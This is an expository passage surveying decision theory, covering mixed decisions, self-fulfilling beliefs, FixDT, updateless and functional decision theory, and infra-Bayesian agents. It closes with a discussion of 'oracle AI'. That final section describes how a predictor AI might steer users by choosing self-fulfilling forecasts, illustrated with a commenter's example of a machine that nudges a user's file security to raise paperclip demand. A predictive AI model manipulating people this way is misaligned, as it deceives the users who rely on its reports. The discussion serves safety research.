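When he leans towards one city, the other looks safer. Suppose his credence that he will go to Aleppo starts at p = 0.3, so that Aleppo is worth 0.7 and Damascus 0.3. He can revise his credences with a simple rule: add to each act's credence the amount, if any, by which its utility exceeds the average he currently expects, then rescale the credences to sum to 1. His average is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so he adds 0.28 to Aleppo's 0.3 and divides by 1.28, which gives 0.453. Further rounds give 0.480, 0.491 and 0.495, and he settles at 1/2, where the two cities look equally good.

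Now suppose the journey lowers his utility by 0.2, a fifth of the value of surviving. Going to Aleppo is then worth 0.8 − p and staying in Damascus is worth p, so the two are equal when p is 0.4. He ends up with a credence of 0.4 that he will travel, and values both options at 0.4. An agent that follows EDT skips this process. It expects to die in whichever city it chooses, so it stays in Damascus to avoid the journey.

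A credence of 1/2 does not seem to settle where the man should go, and he still has to spend the next day somewhere. Arntzenius calls such an outcome a mixed decision, and tentatively takes it to consist only of the agent's credences about his own acts when deliberation ends. On that view decision theory assesses those credences rather than acts, which he concedes is odd. He considers using a chance device to choose, but people seldom have one, and an agent that did would have extra options and so a different decision problem. A causal theorist could instead say that the man may go to either city, because at 1/2 they are equally good. But once he notices that he has set out for Aleppo, he has reason to turn back.

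In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that in many of these cases Arntzenius's proposal relies on an incorrect way of computing expected utilities. He tentatively prefers a proposal by Joyce that leads to a similar process of deliberation.

The man's confidence that he has an even chance is strange, and it also leads him to waste money and pass up a better chance of surviving. The article *Death in Damascus* reports an objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky put to Joyce. Someone offers the man a ticket for $1 that pays $11 if he survives. At the equilibrium the ticket seems to be worth $5.50, so he buys it, although he knows that Death is never wrong and so the ticket will never pay. The post *Dicing with death* discusses a related case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, in which the man can pay to have his city chosen by a coin that Death cannot predict. He already gives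 himself an even chance without the coin, so he refuses to pay, even though half of those who toss it survive and everyone who refuses dies. These objections count against treating the 50% calculated from the intervention as the man's actual chance of survival, and repeating the calculation more often doesn't answer them.

Schwarz questions whether indecision is an equilibrium. He sets the value of death at −10 and of survival at 0, so in Skyrms's model, each city and indecision all score −5. But if Death can foresee how the man's indecision will end, remaining undecided means certain death and should score −10. Either city then looks better than remaining undecided, and deliberation may have no equilibrium.

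### Beliefs that affect their own accuracy

So far, the agent has used its beliefs to choose an act. In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves asked which beliefs an agent should have if it cares only about their accuracy and its beliefs affect what is true.

In her case *Leap*, Bob is about to jump over a chasm, and if he jumps with credence x that he will succeed, his chance of success is x. The response function is f(x) = x, so every credence is a fixed point and the evidence cannot favour one over another. Accuracy narrows the choice somewhat. If inaccuracy is the squared distance between the credence and the truth (1 for success, 0 for failure), its expected value is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 at x = 0.5 and zero at x = 0 and x = 1. Bob can therefore be perfectly accurate by being certain that he will make it or certain that he will fall, and only his wish to survive favours the first.

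Something similar, though less exact, happens with ordinary self-confidence. *On decision-prediction fixed points* gives the example that people who believe they can improve work at it, while those who doubt it don't try, so they don't improve. The post advises choosing the most productive belief. A commenter objects that someone may know he will stay in bed while wishing he wouldn't. His prediction is accurate, but the part of him that wants to get up has no control over it.

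*Embezzlement* is a harder case. Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague has stolen money. The colleague had an opportunity to tamper with files that she has since read, and he is very good at predicting her beliefs. If he predicted that her credence in his guilt would be x, the chance that he scrambled the files is x. If he did, each statement in them is as likely to be false as true; otherwise, they are all true.

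Suppose the files contain ten statements. If Charlie is certain that her colleague is guilty, she makes no error about him, but she must give each statement a credence of 1/2. Her error is then 0.25 per statement, or 2.5 in total. If she is certain that he is innocent, her error about him is 1, the largest possible, but the files are then intact and she can believe all ten statements without error. Conditioning on her own credence therefore favours the false belief whenever there are more than four statements. The causal version of the theory avoids this, since the colleague has already tampered with the files or left them alone, and her beliefs now cannot change that.

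But suppose he reads her mind first and scrambles the files afterwards. Her belief now causes the damage, and a causal theory that counts total accuracy will also recommend believing that he is innocent. Philosophers call such offers epistemic bribes. Greaves found that a causal theory handles most of her puzzles well but that some resist every theory of this kind. The *Counterfactualism Handout*, which defends believing what would be true if one believed it, lists epistemic bribes among the main worries about that view. *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2017) answers that beliefs ought to fit the world, so one should judge a state of belief by how well it fits, not by the effects of adopting it.

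A simpler way to exclude the bribe is to require that every belief be a fixed point, meaning that it stays accurate once the agent holds it. Charlie's belief that the colleague is innocent fails this requirement because the colleague is guilty whatever Charlie believes. The requirement still allows Bob to be certain that he will make the jump, since he will make it if he is certain.

### FixDT

Demski (2023) builds a decision theory on this requirement in *FixDT*, short for fixed-point decision theory. Scott Garrabrant chose the name, and Demski credits most of the ideas to Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and several others.

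Ordinary decision theory starts from a probability distribution p, which gives a probability to every way the world might be. If the world reacts to p, starting with a particular p already commits the agent to one of several possible futures. Bob, for example, would leap or fall depending on the credence he started with. In FixDT the agent starts instead with a map b from probability distributions to probability distributions, where b(p) is the distribution the agent thinks would hold if it believed p. If the agent thinks its beliefs have no influence, b returns the same distribution for every input, which amounts to an ordinary prior.

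The agent then settles on a distribution p that satisfies two conditions:

- **Epistemic constraint:** b(p) = p, so that p is still right by the agent's own lights once the agent believes it.
- **Instrumental constraint:** no other fixed point of b has a higher expected utility.

For the newspaper, b is the response function f, and the epistemic constraint leaves the forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A newspaper that wants as few bank runs as possible announces 0.1. An owner who had bet against the bank would follow the same rule and announce 0.9, which would be just as accurate.

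Printing 0 would lead to even fewer runs. If depositors respond to the printed number, FixDT forbids this only because the forecast would be false. If the world responds to what the agent really believes, there is another reason to rule it out. An agent that adopts a credence of 0 because it expects this to produce a risk of 8.1% in fact expects 8.1%. A world that responds to that expectation produces a risk of f(0.081), or about 9.3%, instead of the 8.1% the agent was aiming for. Repeating this reasoning with each new expectation leads back to 10%.

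Maps of this kind are also useful for combining partial knowledge. Suppose one hypothesis is only that bank A has a 20% chance of failing, and another is only that banks A and B will fail together or survive together. Each hypothesis becomes a map that adjusts p to satisfy its own condition and otherwise changes as little as possible. The agent can average the two maps with any weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1:

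b(p) = w₁b₁(p) + w₂b₂(p).

The average leaves p unchanged if p gives each bank a 20% chance of failing and rules out exactly one bank failing. There are no other fixed points, provided p doesn't start by ruling out joint failure or joint survival. The agent ends up satisfying both conditions exactly, whatever the weights, whereas averaging two ordinary priors would produce a compromise between them.

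### Actions as self-fulfilling beliefs

FixDT so far only selects probabilities, but an agent also has to act. Demski proposes connecting the agent's body directly to its beliefs. Suppose a robot's motor turns on with exactly the probability the robot assigns to its turning on. Every probability is then a fixed point. If a running motor has utility 5 and an idle one has utility 2, the best fixed point is certainty that the motor will run, so the robot believes this and the motor runs. The robot has taken the action with the highest expected utility without a separate step for choosing it.

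The connection doesn't have to be exact. If the motor turns on whenever the robot's credence exceeds 3/4 and otherwise stays off, the only fixed points are 0 and 1. The robot can still choose between them. Demski treats the agent's influence on other people in the same way. His fingers type what he expects them to type, and a general's troops go where the general expects. An action is a part of the world that responds to the agent's probabilities. This definition suits an embedded agent such as Emmy.

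Demski suggests that observations can work similarly, as maps that set some probabilities based on the state of the world. If such a map had enough weight in the average, its effect would resemble ordinary updating on evidence, under some further assumptions.

The result is not always ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, let q be the agent's credence that it will take one box, and suppose it acts with exactly that probability. If b also includes the predictor's accuracy, the opaque box contains the million with probability 0.1 + 0.8q. Every q is a fixed point, and expected value rises from $101,000 at q = 0 to $900,000 at q = 1, so an agent that follows FixDT with this map takes one box. This choice fails Jeffrey's test because, given the agent's final beliefs, taking the second box as well would add $1,000. FixDT compares whole belief states, in which the prediction changes along with the act,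 so it never compares the two acts under the same beliefs.

An agent with a different map could take both boxes. For example, if the probability of the million stays at 0.5 for every q, the best fixed point is q = 0. The old choice between conditioning and intervening therefore becomes a question about which map the agent should have. Demski is unsure whether to read b as a causal account, and FixDT doesn't settle the matter.

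The same holds for cooperation. If two large depositors each believe the other will be exactly as likely as they are to leave their money in the bank, each can pick the fixed point at which both almost certainly leave it in. Demski concedes that this is little better than what EDT already offers to agents that believe they are correlated. FixDT would be a bigger advance if it explained how agents could come to hold that belief and be right.

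It does help with mixed decisions, at least for a machine. If a robot's motor responds to a credence of 1/2 by running half the time, the robot needs no further reason to act. But the robot then in effect contains the chance device that Arntzenius thought people usually lack.

### When no belief fits, or the world reacts to something else

The epistemic constraint can be impossible to meet, because some sentences have no fixed point, meaning a probability that is still right once the agent assigns it. For example, let X be the sentence "My probability for X is below 1/2." If the agent gives X a probability below 1/2, X is true and the right probability is 1. If it gives X a probability of 1/2 or more, X is false and the right probability is 0.

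Demski avoids this by requiring b to be continuous, so that b can only approximate the jump. For example, b could fall in a straight line from 1 at a probability of 0.49 to 0 at 0.5. It then has a fixed point at about 0.495. This is below 1/2, so X is true, but the agent has given it a probability just under one half. Demski justifies the requirement by noting that b describes how the agent forms its beliefs and need not be an exact account of the world. Continuity then reflects a limit on how well the agent knows itself. That seems fair to assume of any real agent, but it means that a fixed point of b can be far from the truth.

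Arntzenius faces the same difficulty with a predictor that rewards an agent only if its final credences about its acts are not all 0 or 1. He replies that the laws of physics are probably continuous, so no physical system could respond to credences that way. The reply is less convincing for X, which contains its own jump and doesn't depend on any predictor. Another option is to let the map return a range of probabilities at the jump, so that 1/2 counts as a fixed point because it lies within that range. Reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, use a similar device.

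FixDT also assumes that the world responds to the agent's probabilities, but it is often unclear which numbers those are. Depositors respond to the printed forecast, while a longtime colleague may respond to what the editor privately thinks. A rival who has obtained the newspaper's software could respond to the whole map b. In that case, choosing a fixed point of b is not enough. The newspaper would need beliefs about how the world responds to different maps, and then perhaps about how it responds to those beliefs. Demski lists this regress as an open problem.

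### Active inference

In active inference, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, actions follow from beliefs, as they do in FixDT. An animal moves its arm by predicting that the arm will move, and its body makes the prediction come true. The agent's beliefs in active inference are biased towards success, so it expects what it wants and then brings it about. FixDT instead uses the agent's preferences only to choose among beliefs that the agent already judges to be accurate.

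Demski considers borrowing the bias because agents may not be able to learn which fixed points exist, and attractive ones seem easier to learn. If a motor runs with probability equal to the robot's credence p that it will run, every credence is a fixed point, but none is attractive. If the motor instead runs with probability p + 0.1(1 − p), it is slightly more likely to run than the robot expects whenever p is below 1. The only fixed point is then p = 1, which is attractive and is ideal for a robot that wants the motor to run.

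He objects that the motor now needs information about which action is better. The more useful the bias, the more of the decision the motor has to make, until it might as well compute the best action from the robot's beliefs and perform it, which would be ordinary decision theory carried out in the motor.

The other possibility is to bias the beliefs themselves, which Demski illustrates with a bank-run example of his own. A broadcaster forecasts how many banks will suffer runs each week, and its analysts find that there are always about 5% more runs than it forecast. Suppose it first forecasts 20 runs. There are 21, so it forecasts 21 the next week and gets about 22, and the number keeps rising. The managers then tell the reporters to publish 10% less than their honest figure. If that figure is 20, they publish 18 and get 18.9 runs. The next week they publish 17 and get 17.9, so the number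 of runs is now falling.

Demski has two objections. First, once the broadcaster adjusts its figures for their effects, it is doubtful that the figures are still probabilities, and they lose the accuracy that made probabilities worth using. Second, the audience may undo the bias by correcting for it. If viewers learn that the broadcaster always takes off 10%, they will read 18 as 20 and behave accordingly, and there will be 21 runs as before. Demski expects the bias to work in some cases and fail in many of those that matter, and he has no general rule for telling which are which.

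## Choosing a policy that the world can anticipate

Newcomb's predictor reacts to what it expects the agent to do, not to the act itself. Around 2009, Wei Dai, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others concluded from this that an agent should choose a policy rather than choose its acts one at a time. It should pick the policy that would turn out best, given that others can anticipate it, and then follow it even when another act looks better at the time.

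### Boxes that the agent can see into

This view differs from both CDT and EDT in Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box only if it predicts that the agent would take just that box if it saw the money there. As before, the predictor is right 90% of the time.

Suppose the agent sees the million. Under the causal rule, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. EDT gives the same figures, because the agent already knows what is in the box and conditioning on its act cannot change that. An agent that follows either theory therefore takes both boxes, and a predictor that knows this usually leaves the second box empty.

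A policy for this problem specifies one act for a full box and one for an empty box, so there are four policies.

| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Expected value in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Take it alone | Take both | $900,100 |
| Take it alone | Take it alone | $900,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $101,000 |
| Take both | Take it alone | $100,100 |

An agent that follows the best of these policies will usually find the million and leave behind $1,000 that it can see.

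Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, point out that a story by Derek Parfit has the same structure. A driver will rescue a man from the desert only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. Once there, he gains nothing by paying. Followers of CDT and EDT would keep the money, so a driver who is good at detecting lies leaves them in the desert. Many people who would take both boxes think that this man should pay.

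The nervous depositor can face a similar choice. Suppose the other depositors care about what he would do if he saw a queue outside the bank. If they expect him to join it, the chance of a run is 60%, and if they expect him to leave his money in, it is 10%. As before, he gets $100 if he withdraws, even after a queue has formed, and if he stays he gets $110 without a run or $60 with one. A policy of withdrawing only when there is a run is worth 0.4 × $110 + 0.6 × $100 = $104 on average, and a policy of always staying is worth 0.9 × $110 + 0.1 × $60 = $105. Always staying is therefore $1 better on average, although it costs him $40 compared with withdrawing whenever a run happens.

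### Updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) proposed what others later named updateless decision theory (UDT). He treats the agent as a program that takes all its memories and observations as input and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs the agent's program, and may also run other programs that always give the same output as the agent's.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives exact formulas for two versions. In the second, known as UDT1.1, the agent scores every policy π, which here is a map from inputs to outputs:

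EU(π) = Σ_E M(π, E) U(E).

Each E is a complete history of the world and U(E) is its utility. M(π, E) is the probability that E happens if the agent's program implements π. The agent finds the policy with the highest score and returns that policy's output for the input the agent actually received. The scores do not depend on the input, so the agent never revises its probabilities based on what it has seen. The table above is an example of this calculation.

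The first version, UDT1, compared only the possible outputs for the input received. This can fail when copies of a program have to do different things. Suppose two offices of the newspaper run the same software, and each has to send a reporter to one of two branches of the bank. If each copy compares only its own outputs, both branches look equally good and both reporters may go to the same one. A policy specifies what each office does, so the best policy sends one reporter to each branch.

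In many cases, an agent that never updates does exactly what an ordinary Bayesian would do. In Dai's example, a program predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls, and is scored on the probability it gave to each colour drawn. The policy with the best average score gives red a probability equal to the share of red balls left, which is 4/9 after one red ball has been drawn.

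In counterfactual mugging, the policy that is best before a coin toss differs from the act that seems best after it. Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If the predictor is never wrong, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950. Paying remains the better policy as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 50.5%. But an agent that is asked for $100 knows that the coin landed heads and that it will get nothing in return. *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that CDT and EDT then refuse, although before the toss both would have favoured agreeing to pay.

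### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares start from CDT and change what the agent intervenes on. In functional decision theory (FDT), the agent intervenes on the output of the mathematical function that it computes when it decides. It picks the action a with the highest value of

E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)].

V is utility, P is the agent's beliefs, x is what it has observed, and FDT(P, G, x) is the output of its own decision procedure for those inputs. G is a diagram of what depends on what, including both causal links and links between systems that compute the same function. For example, two calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other's result. Yudkowsky and Soares call this second kind of link subjunctive dependence. The calculators' colours aren't linked this way even if both are pink, because painting one green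 would leave the other pink.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor's forecast depends on what the agent's function returns for a full box. Setting that output to "take one" gives the second box a 90% chance of being full, and setting it to "take both" gives it a 10% chance. The agent uses these probabilities even when it can see the million. Its observation only determines whether it is choosing the output for a full box or for an empty one. If the agent would take both boxes when the second is empty, setting the output for a full box to "take one" is worth $900,100 and setting it to "take both" is worth $101,000, as in the table.

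FDT is also supposed to improve on EDT by ignoring correlations that don't come from a shared computation. In the traditional test, a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for smoking. This has the same structure as the case of the parasite and the kitten, and FDT gives the same answer as CDT. But Yudkowsky and Soares consider the problem badly confused, because it works only if the agents don't know their own desires, and they recommend that philosophers abandon it.

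They prefer a case in which an honest predictor writes to a homeowner who may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. It sends the letter only if she either has no termites and will pay the predictor $1,000 on reading it, or has termites and will not pay. Once she has the letter, paying proves that she has no termites, so EDT recommends paying. FDT recommends refusing, because paying does not affect whether she has termites. This counts against EDT only if the homeowner updates on the letter first. An EDT agent who compared policies in advance would also refuse, since a policy of paying costs $1,000 whenever there are no termites and leaves the chance of termites unchanged.

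Another of their cases is harder for EDT. An agent can take $1 or $100, and very rarely a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would have done, after which it needs a $1,000 check-up. An agent convinced that it always takes $1 will see taking $100 as a sign of a cosmic ray, and so expect a net loss of $900 from it. It therefore takes $1, which confirms its belief. Both this belief and the belief that it always takes $100 are fixed points, and FixDT would select the second, which is better. An evidentialist who can choose among fixed points this way avoids the problem without FDT.

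### Judging a policy by its worst case

UDT and FDT need a probability for each way the world might respond to a policy. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is for agents that cannot supply all of these probabilities. The usual guarantees for a Bayesian learner require its prior to give the true world some weight, a condition called a grain of truth, but an agent that is smaller than its world can hardly list every possibility. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead hold a set of hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them, which is known as Knightian uncertainty.

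Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe a simplified form. Each member of the set consists of a probability distribution μ over histories, a scale λ and an offset b, and it assigns a policy the value

λ E_μ[u] + b,

where E_μ[u] is the policy's expected utility under μ. The agent judges each policy by the lowest value that any member gives it, and picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. Where it does have probabilities, it takes ordinary averages. If the set has only one member, the agent is simply a Bayesian.

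The offset prevents the agent from abandoning its plans when it learns something. Suppose a lamp will turn green or red with equal probability. On green, the agent receives a payment. On red, it chooses between a sure $20 and a gamble. Under hypothesis A, green pays $100 and the gamble pays nothing. Under hypothesis B, green pays nothing and the gamble pays $60. Before the lamp comes on, planning to gamble has an expected value of $50 under A and $30 under B, while planning to take the sure payment has an expected value of $60 under A and $10 under B. The agent plans to gamble because the lower of its two expected values is $30, compared with $10 for the sure payment.

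Now the lamp turns red. If the agent simply discards the green branch, the gamble is worth $0 at worst and the sure payment $20, so the agent switches. The infra-Bayesian update instead stores the value of the green branch in the offset, which is 0.5 × $100 = $50 for A and $0 for B. The worst cases are then still $30 and $10, and the agent gambles as planned. (The update ends with a rescaling that leaves the ranking unchanged.)

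An agent can represent a world that anticipates it by letting its set of hypotheses vary with its policy. For each policy, the agent finds the worst hypothesis in the set that would apply if it followed that policy. The hypotheses then include a predictor's response to the policy.

### The first experiments with an infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues describe their program as the first implementation of such an agent for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The program handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, so an action never affects the situation the agent faces next. When they gave it a single hypothesis, its results exactly matched an ordinary Bayesian agent's.

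They then tested it on a gambling machine with two arms. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, because its worst case is 0.4 and the first arm's is 0.3. The agent's regret, or shortfall from the best available policy, can reach 0.3 per pull, when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. Always pulling the first arm can bring the regret to 0.5 per pull. The Bayesian agents in the test were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

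The other comparison involved learning. One arm gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in "risky" worlds the better arm occasionally caused a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with the correct prior both had a median regret of 9.6 and a catastrophe rate of 4%, while a Bayesian agent whose prior gave risky worlds only a 1% probability had a median regret of 609.6 and a catastrophe rate of 65%. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

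The reported regrets are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which one pull in a hundred triggers the trap. If r is the probability that the world is risky, the better arm is then worth 0.7 − 10r and the other arm 0.3. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm was which would avoid the trap if it thought the chance of a risky world was above 4%. The experiment shows that a badly wrong prior is dangerous, but a moderately cautious Bayesian might have done just as well in the risky worlds.

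In this version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent's policy is to take only the opaque box with probability p, and the predictor reads that policy. At 90% accuracy, the expected reward in dollars is 10 × (0.1 + 0.8p) + (1 − p), or 2 + 7p, so the best policy is always to take one box, which earns $9 on average. Taking one box is optimal whenever the accuracy is above 55%, and the simulated agent consistently found the optimal policy.

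Aryal and colleagues describe this as outperforming classical decision theories. It does outperform CDT, which would take both boxes, but they acknowledge that EDT also takes one box. They object that EDT does so for the wrong reason and can go wrong in similar problems, but this test doesn't show either. The experiment also provides little evidence about infra-Bayesianism in particular. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no range of hypotheses to be cautious about. Any program that compared whole policies by their expected reward would have done the same.

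### An agent that may be the prediction

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) keeps the causal rule and changes what the agent believes about itself. The predictor may have made its forecast by simulating the agent, in which case an agent facing the boxes cannot tell whether it is real or simulated. Taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million if the agent is simulated, but loses $1,000 if the agent is real. With equal credence in each, the expected gain from taking one box rather than two is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

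A predictor that is right 90% of the time can be modelled as one that simulates the agent with probability 0.8 and otherwise tosses a coin. On average, there are then 0.8 simulated agents for each real one. Under a rule called Generalised Thirding, the agent divides its credence in these proportions, so it assigns probability 0.8/1.8, or 4/9, to being the simulation. Taking one box is then better than taking both by about $443,889. Multiplied by 1.8, this equals the $799,000 difference between what the two policies are worth in advance ($900,000 and $101,000). The figures match because, under this rule, the causal advantage of an act is proportional to the gain in advance from shifting the policy slightly towards it. An agent that already follows the best policy therefore has no causal reason to deviate from it.

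Cooper and colleagues extend this to people and programs that resemble the agent without simulating it. Their method works whenever the others' behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy, but bad policies can also be ratifiable under it. In one example, Dorothea decides whether to cooperate with her twin, whose own chance of cooperating rises with Dorothea's along an S-shaped curve. Three policies are ratifiable: never cooperating, cooperating with probability 0.36 and cooperating with probability 0.88. Of all policies, cooperating with probability 0.88 is the best, with an expected utility of about 2.19, and cooperating with probability 0.36 is the worst, at about 1.68. If the others' behaviour can change discontinuously, then in some problems no reasonable assignment of credences makes the best policy ratifiable.

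The argument also works only if the simulated agent cares how much money the real one gets. It is much less natural when the predictor relies on the agent's past record, since the record contains no simulated agent facing a choice between boxes. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with any prediction that is sure to match its behaviour. Accepting this would commit a causal theorist to much more than the possibility of a literal simulation.

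### Paying for gains that are out of reach

Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he objects that FDT gives absurd advice to agents for whom the prediction has already gone badly. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and is certain never to be in such a situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers tend to leave people alone if they expect a refusal. But this person has already been threatened, so refusing can't prevent the threat. Similarly, once a run begins, the depositor who always stays loses $40 by following a policy that can no longer prevent the run.

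The philosopher William MacAskill devised a more extreme case. An agent must take one of two boxes and can see a bomb in the left one. Taking the right one costs a small fee. A predictor that is wrong once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because it predicted that the agent would take the right box. FDT recommends the left box, since an agent whose function gives that output will almost never find a bomb in it. But this agent has found one, so following FDT means burning to death to avoid the fee.

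Yudkowsky and Soares answer that one should judge a theory by how well its followers do, and that people who would take both transparent boxes usually find the second one empty. They add that followers of CDT and EDT would bind themselves to take one box if they could do so before the prediction. A follower of EDT would also pay for a blindfold, since an agent that couldn't see the million would take one box. They argue that a correct theory should not advise people to stop using it. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept this inconsistency. They think a commitment can be worth making even if it is not worth keeping, as in Kavka's toxin puzzle.

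Schwarz replies that which agents do better depends on which ones we count. Those that take both boxes get $1,000 more among agents that see a full box, but those that would take one box get more among all agents that enter the game. He grants that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its whole lifetime should count in the second way, and that selfish agents might then do better with FDT. But he would rather build a causal agent that cares about others, or one too proud to give in to blackmail. He also doesn't think the engineer's reasons make it rational to refuse once the threat has been made.

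Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. The two sides disagree less than it seems, though, because both can agree on what to commit to beforehand. An engineer always chooses beforehand, so the case for evaluating policies is strong for engineering, even if he is right about the person who has already received the threat.

### Supposing that a function had a different output

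The output of a function for a given input is a mathematical fact. If an agent's function returns "take one", supposing that it returns "take both" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 3159. Schwarz points out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. So from the supposition that the function returns "take both", one could derive that the second box would be empty and also that it would be full.

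Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproven conjecture were false, even though it may be true. People can also, to some extent, notice when others are predicting them and take that into account. This helps an agent that hasn't yet worked out what it will do more than it helps one that already knows. For now, FDT takes the diagram G as given, much as CDT does with a causal diagram. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has explained how to infer causal diagrams from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares had no such method for dependence between computations, and called the lack of one perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

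Schwarz suggests supposing instead that one is the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar supposition, that the agent uses a different function, but rejected it because the predictor has modelled the agent's actual function. The agent would therefore still have to imagine the predictor responding as if that function had behaved differently.

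In practice, predictors seldom run an exact copy of the agent. If a predictor relies on a brain scan or a record of past choices, it is unclear whether its forecast depends on the agent's decision function or is only correlated with it. This matters because FDT recommends taking one box in the first case and both in the second. Spohn's causal argument for taking one box also depended on where the predictor got its information.

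### Responses that the agent has to know

All these approaches start with a description of how the world responds to policies. Dai assumes that a "mathematical intuition" supplies M, and says he doesn't know how it would work. Cooper and colleagues take as given how others' behaviour depends on the agent's policy, and Aryal and colleagues told their agent how accurate the predictor was.

The newspaper's response function f describes readers who are used to a paper that prints what it believes. If the editor adopts a policy of printing zero for every bank, readers will eventually notice and stop paying attention, and f will no longer describe them. To compare policies, the editor would need a separate response function for each one, but has only observed the results of the present policy.

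Infra-Bayesianism offers a partial answer, because an agent that is unsure how others will respond to its policy can consider a range of possibilities and judge each policy by its worst case. Suppose the depositor knows only that a reputation for always staying would keep the chance of a run somewhere between 10% and 30%. In the worst case, always staying is worth 0.7 × $110 + 0.3 × $60 = $95. Withdrawing only when there is a run is still worth $104, so he should do that. Always staying would be better only if he could be sure it kept the chance of a run below 12%.

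## Forecasting without steering

An agent that chooses its policy in this way uses its influence to get the outcomes it prefers. Many people would instead want a forecaster to report what it expects, without choosing among the futures that its report could cause. This matters for proposals to build an "oracle AI", which would answer questions about the world without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system might be safer than one that acts, unless it uses its answers to steer events.

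Demski dramatised the worry in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019). A company has a machine that predicts whatever people ask about and learns by adjusting itself to fit what later happens. An intern points out that people act on its answers, so a prediction that stocks will rise makes them rise. Some questions have several answers that would come true once given, and the intern argues that the machine must somehow choose between them. A mathematician objects that adjusting to past observations is different from planning, and that the machine might keep changing its answer without ever settling on a self-fulfilling one. Demski did not mean any of his characters to be entirely right.

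### A predictor with no concept of itself

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that such a machine would not look for self-fulfilling answers by default. He expects learning programs to treat data about themselves like any other data. The machine's model of the world might include a device called Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate predictions, but it would not identify that device as the machine itself.

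He contrasts it with a stock analyst who thinks that Acme's shares are overpriced and will still be overpriced in a month. Before publishing, the analyst notices that readers will sell their shares, which would make his forecast false, so he looks for one that will still be true after people have read it. A program that only turns data into predictions doesn't take this extra step of searching for a fixed point, and it can't use its own answer as data because it has no answer until it has finished calculating.

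The machine may still need to predict itself, for instance when a question depends on what it will output next. A full simulation of itself would contain another simulation, and so on without end. Maxwell supposes that a practical system would instead use a rough description of itself, such as "this device often makes gloomy predictions that come true". It might then make a gloomy prediction too, but it would not have chosen that prediction for being self-fulfilling.

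A commenter called Bunthut showed that a rough description can be enough. Suppose the machine believes that the box on the user's desk always gives whichever self-fulfilling answer leads to the most paperclips. The user asks how likely his digital records are to last a hundred years. The answer depends on how hard he tries to protect them, which depends on what the box tells him. The machine reasons that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling probability, because a user with insecure files keeps more on paper and needs more paperclips. It concludes that this probability is correct and reports it. The machine has steered the user without knowing that it is the box, and its belief about the box is true only because it holds that belief.

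Another commenter, evhub, doubted that a capable predictor would lack a concept of itself for long. evhub argued that training tends to favour simple models, and that a model that uses the same machinery to make predictions and to represent the predictor is simpler than one that stores the information twice. John_Maxwell answered that a program doesn't automatically know how it works, just as people aren't born understanding the brain. Neither had evidence from a real system.

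Lukas Finnveden's objection led to more agreement. If engineers train the machine on a fixed record of past events, its predictions cannot change the outcomes used to score it. If they instead let it predict the future and then adjust it according to what happens, they will favour versions whose predictions come true, including versions that cause the outcomes they predict. Maxwell replied that he had been thinking of training on a fixed record.

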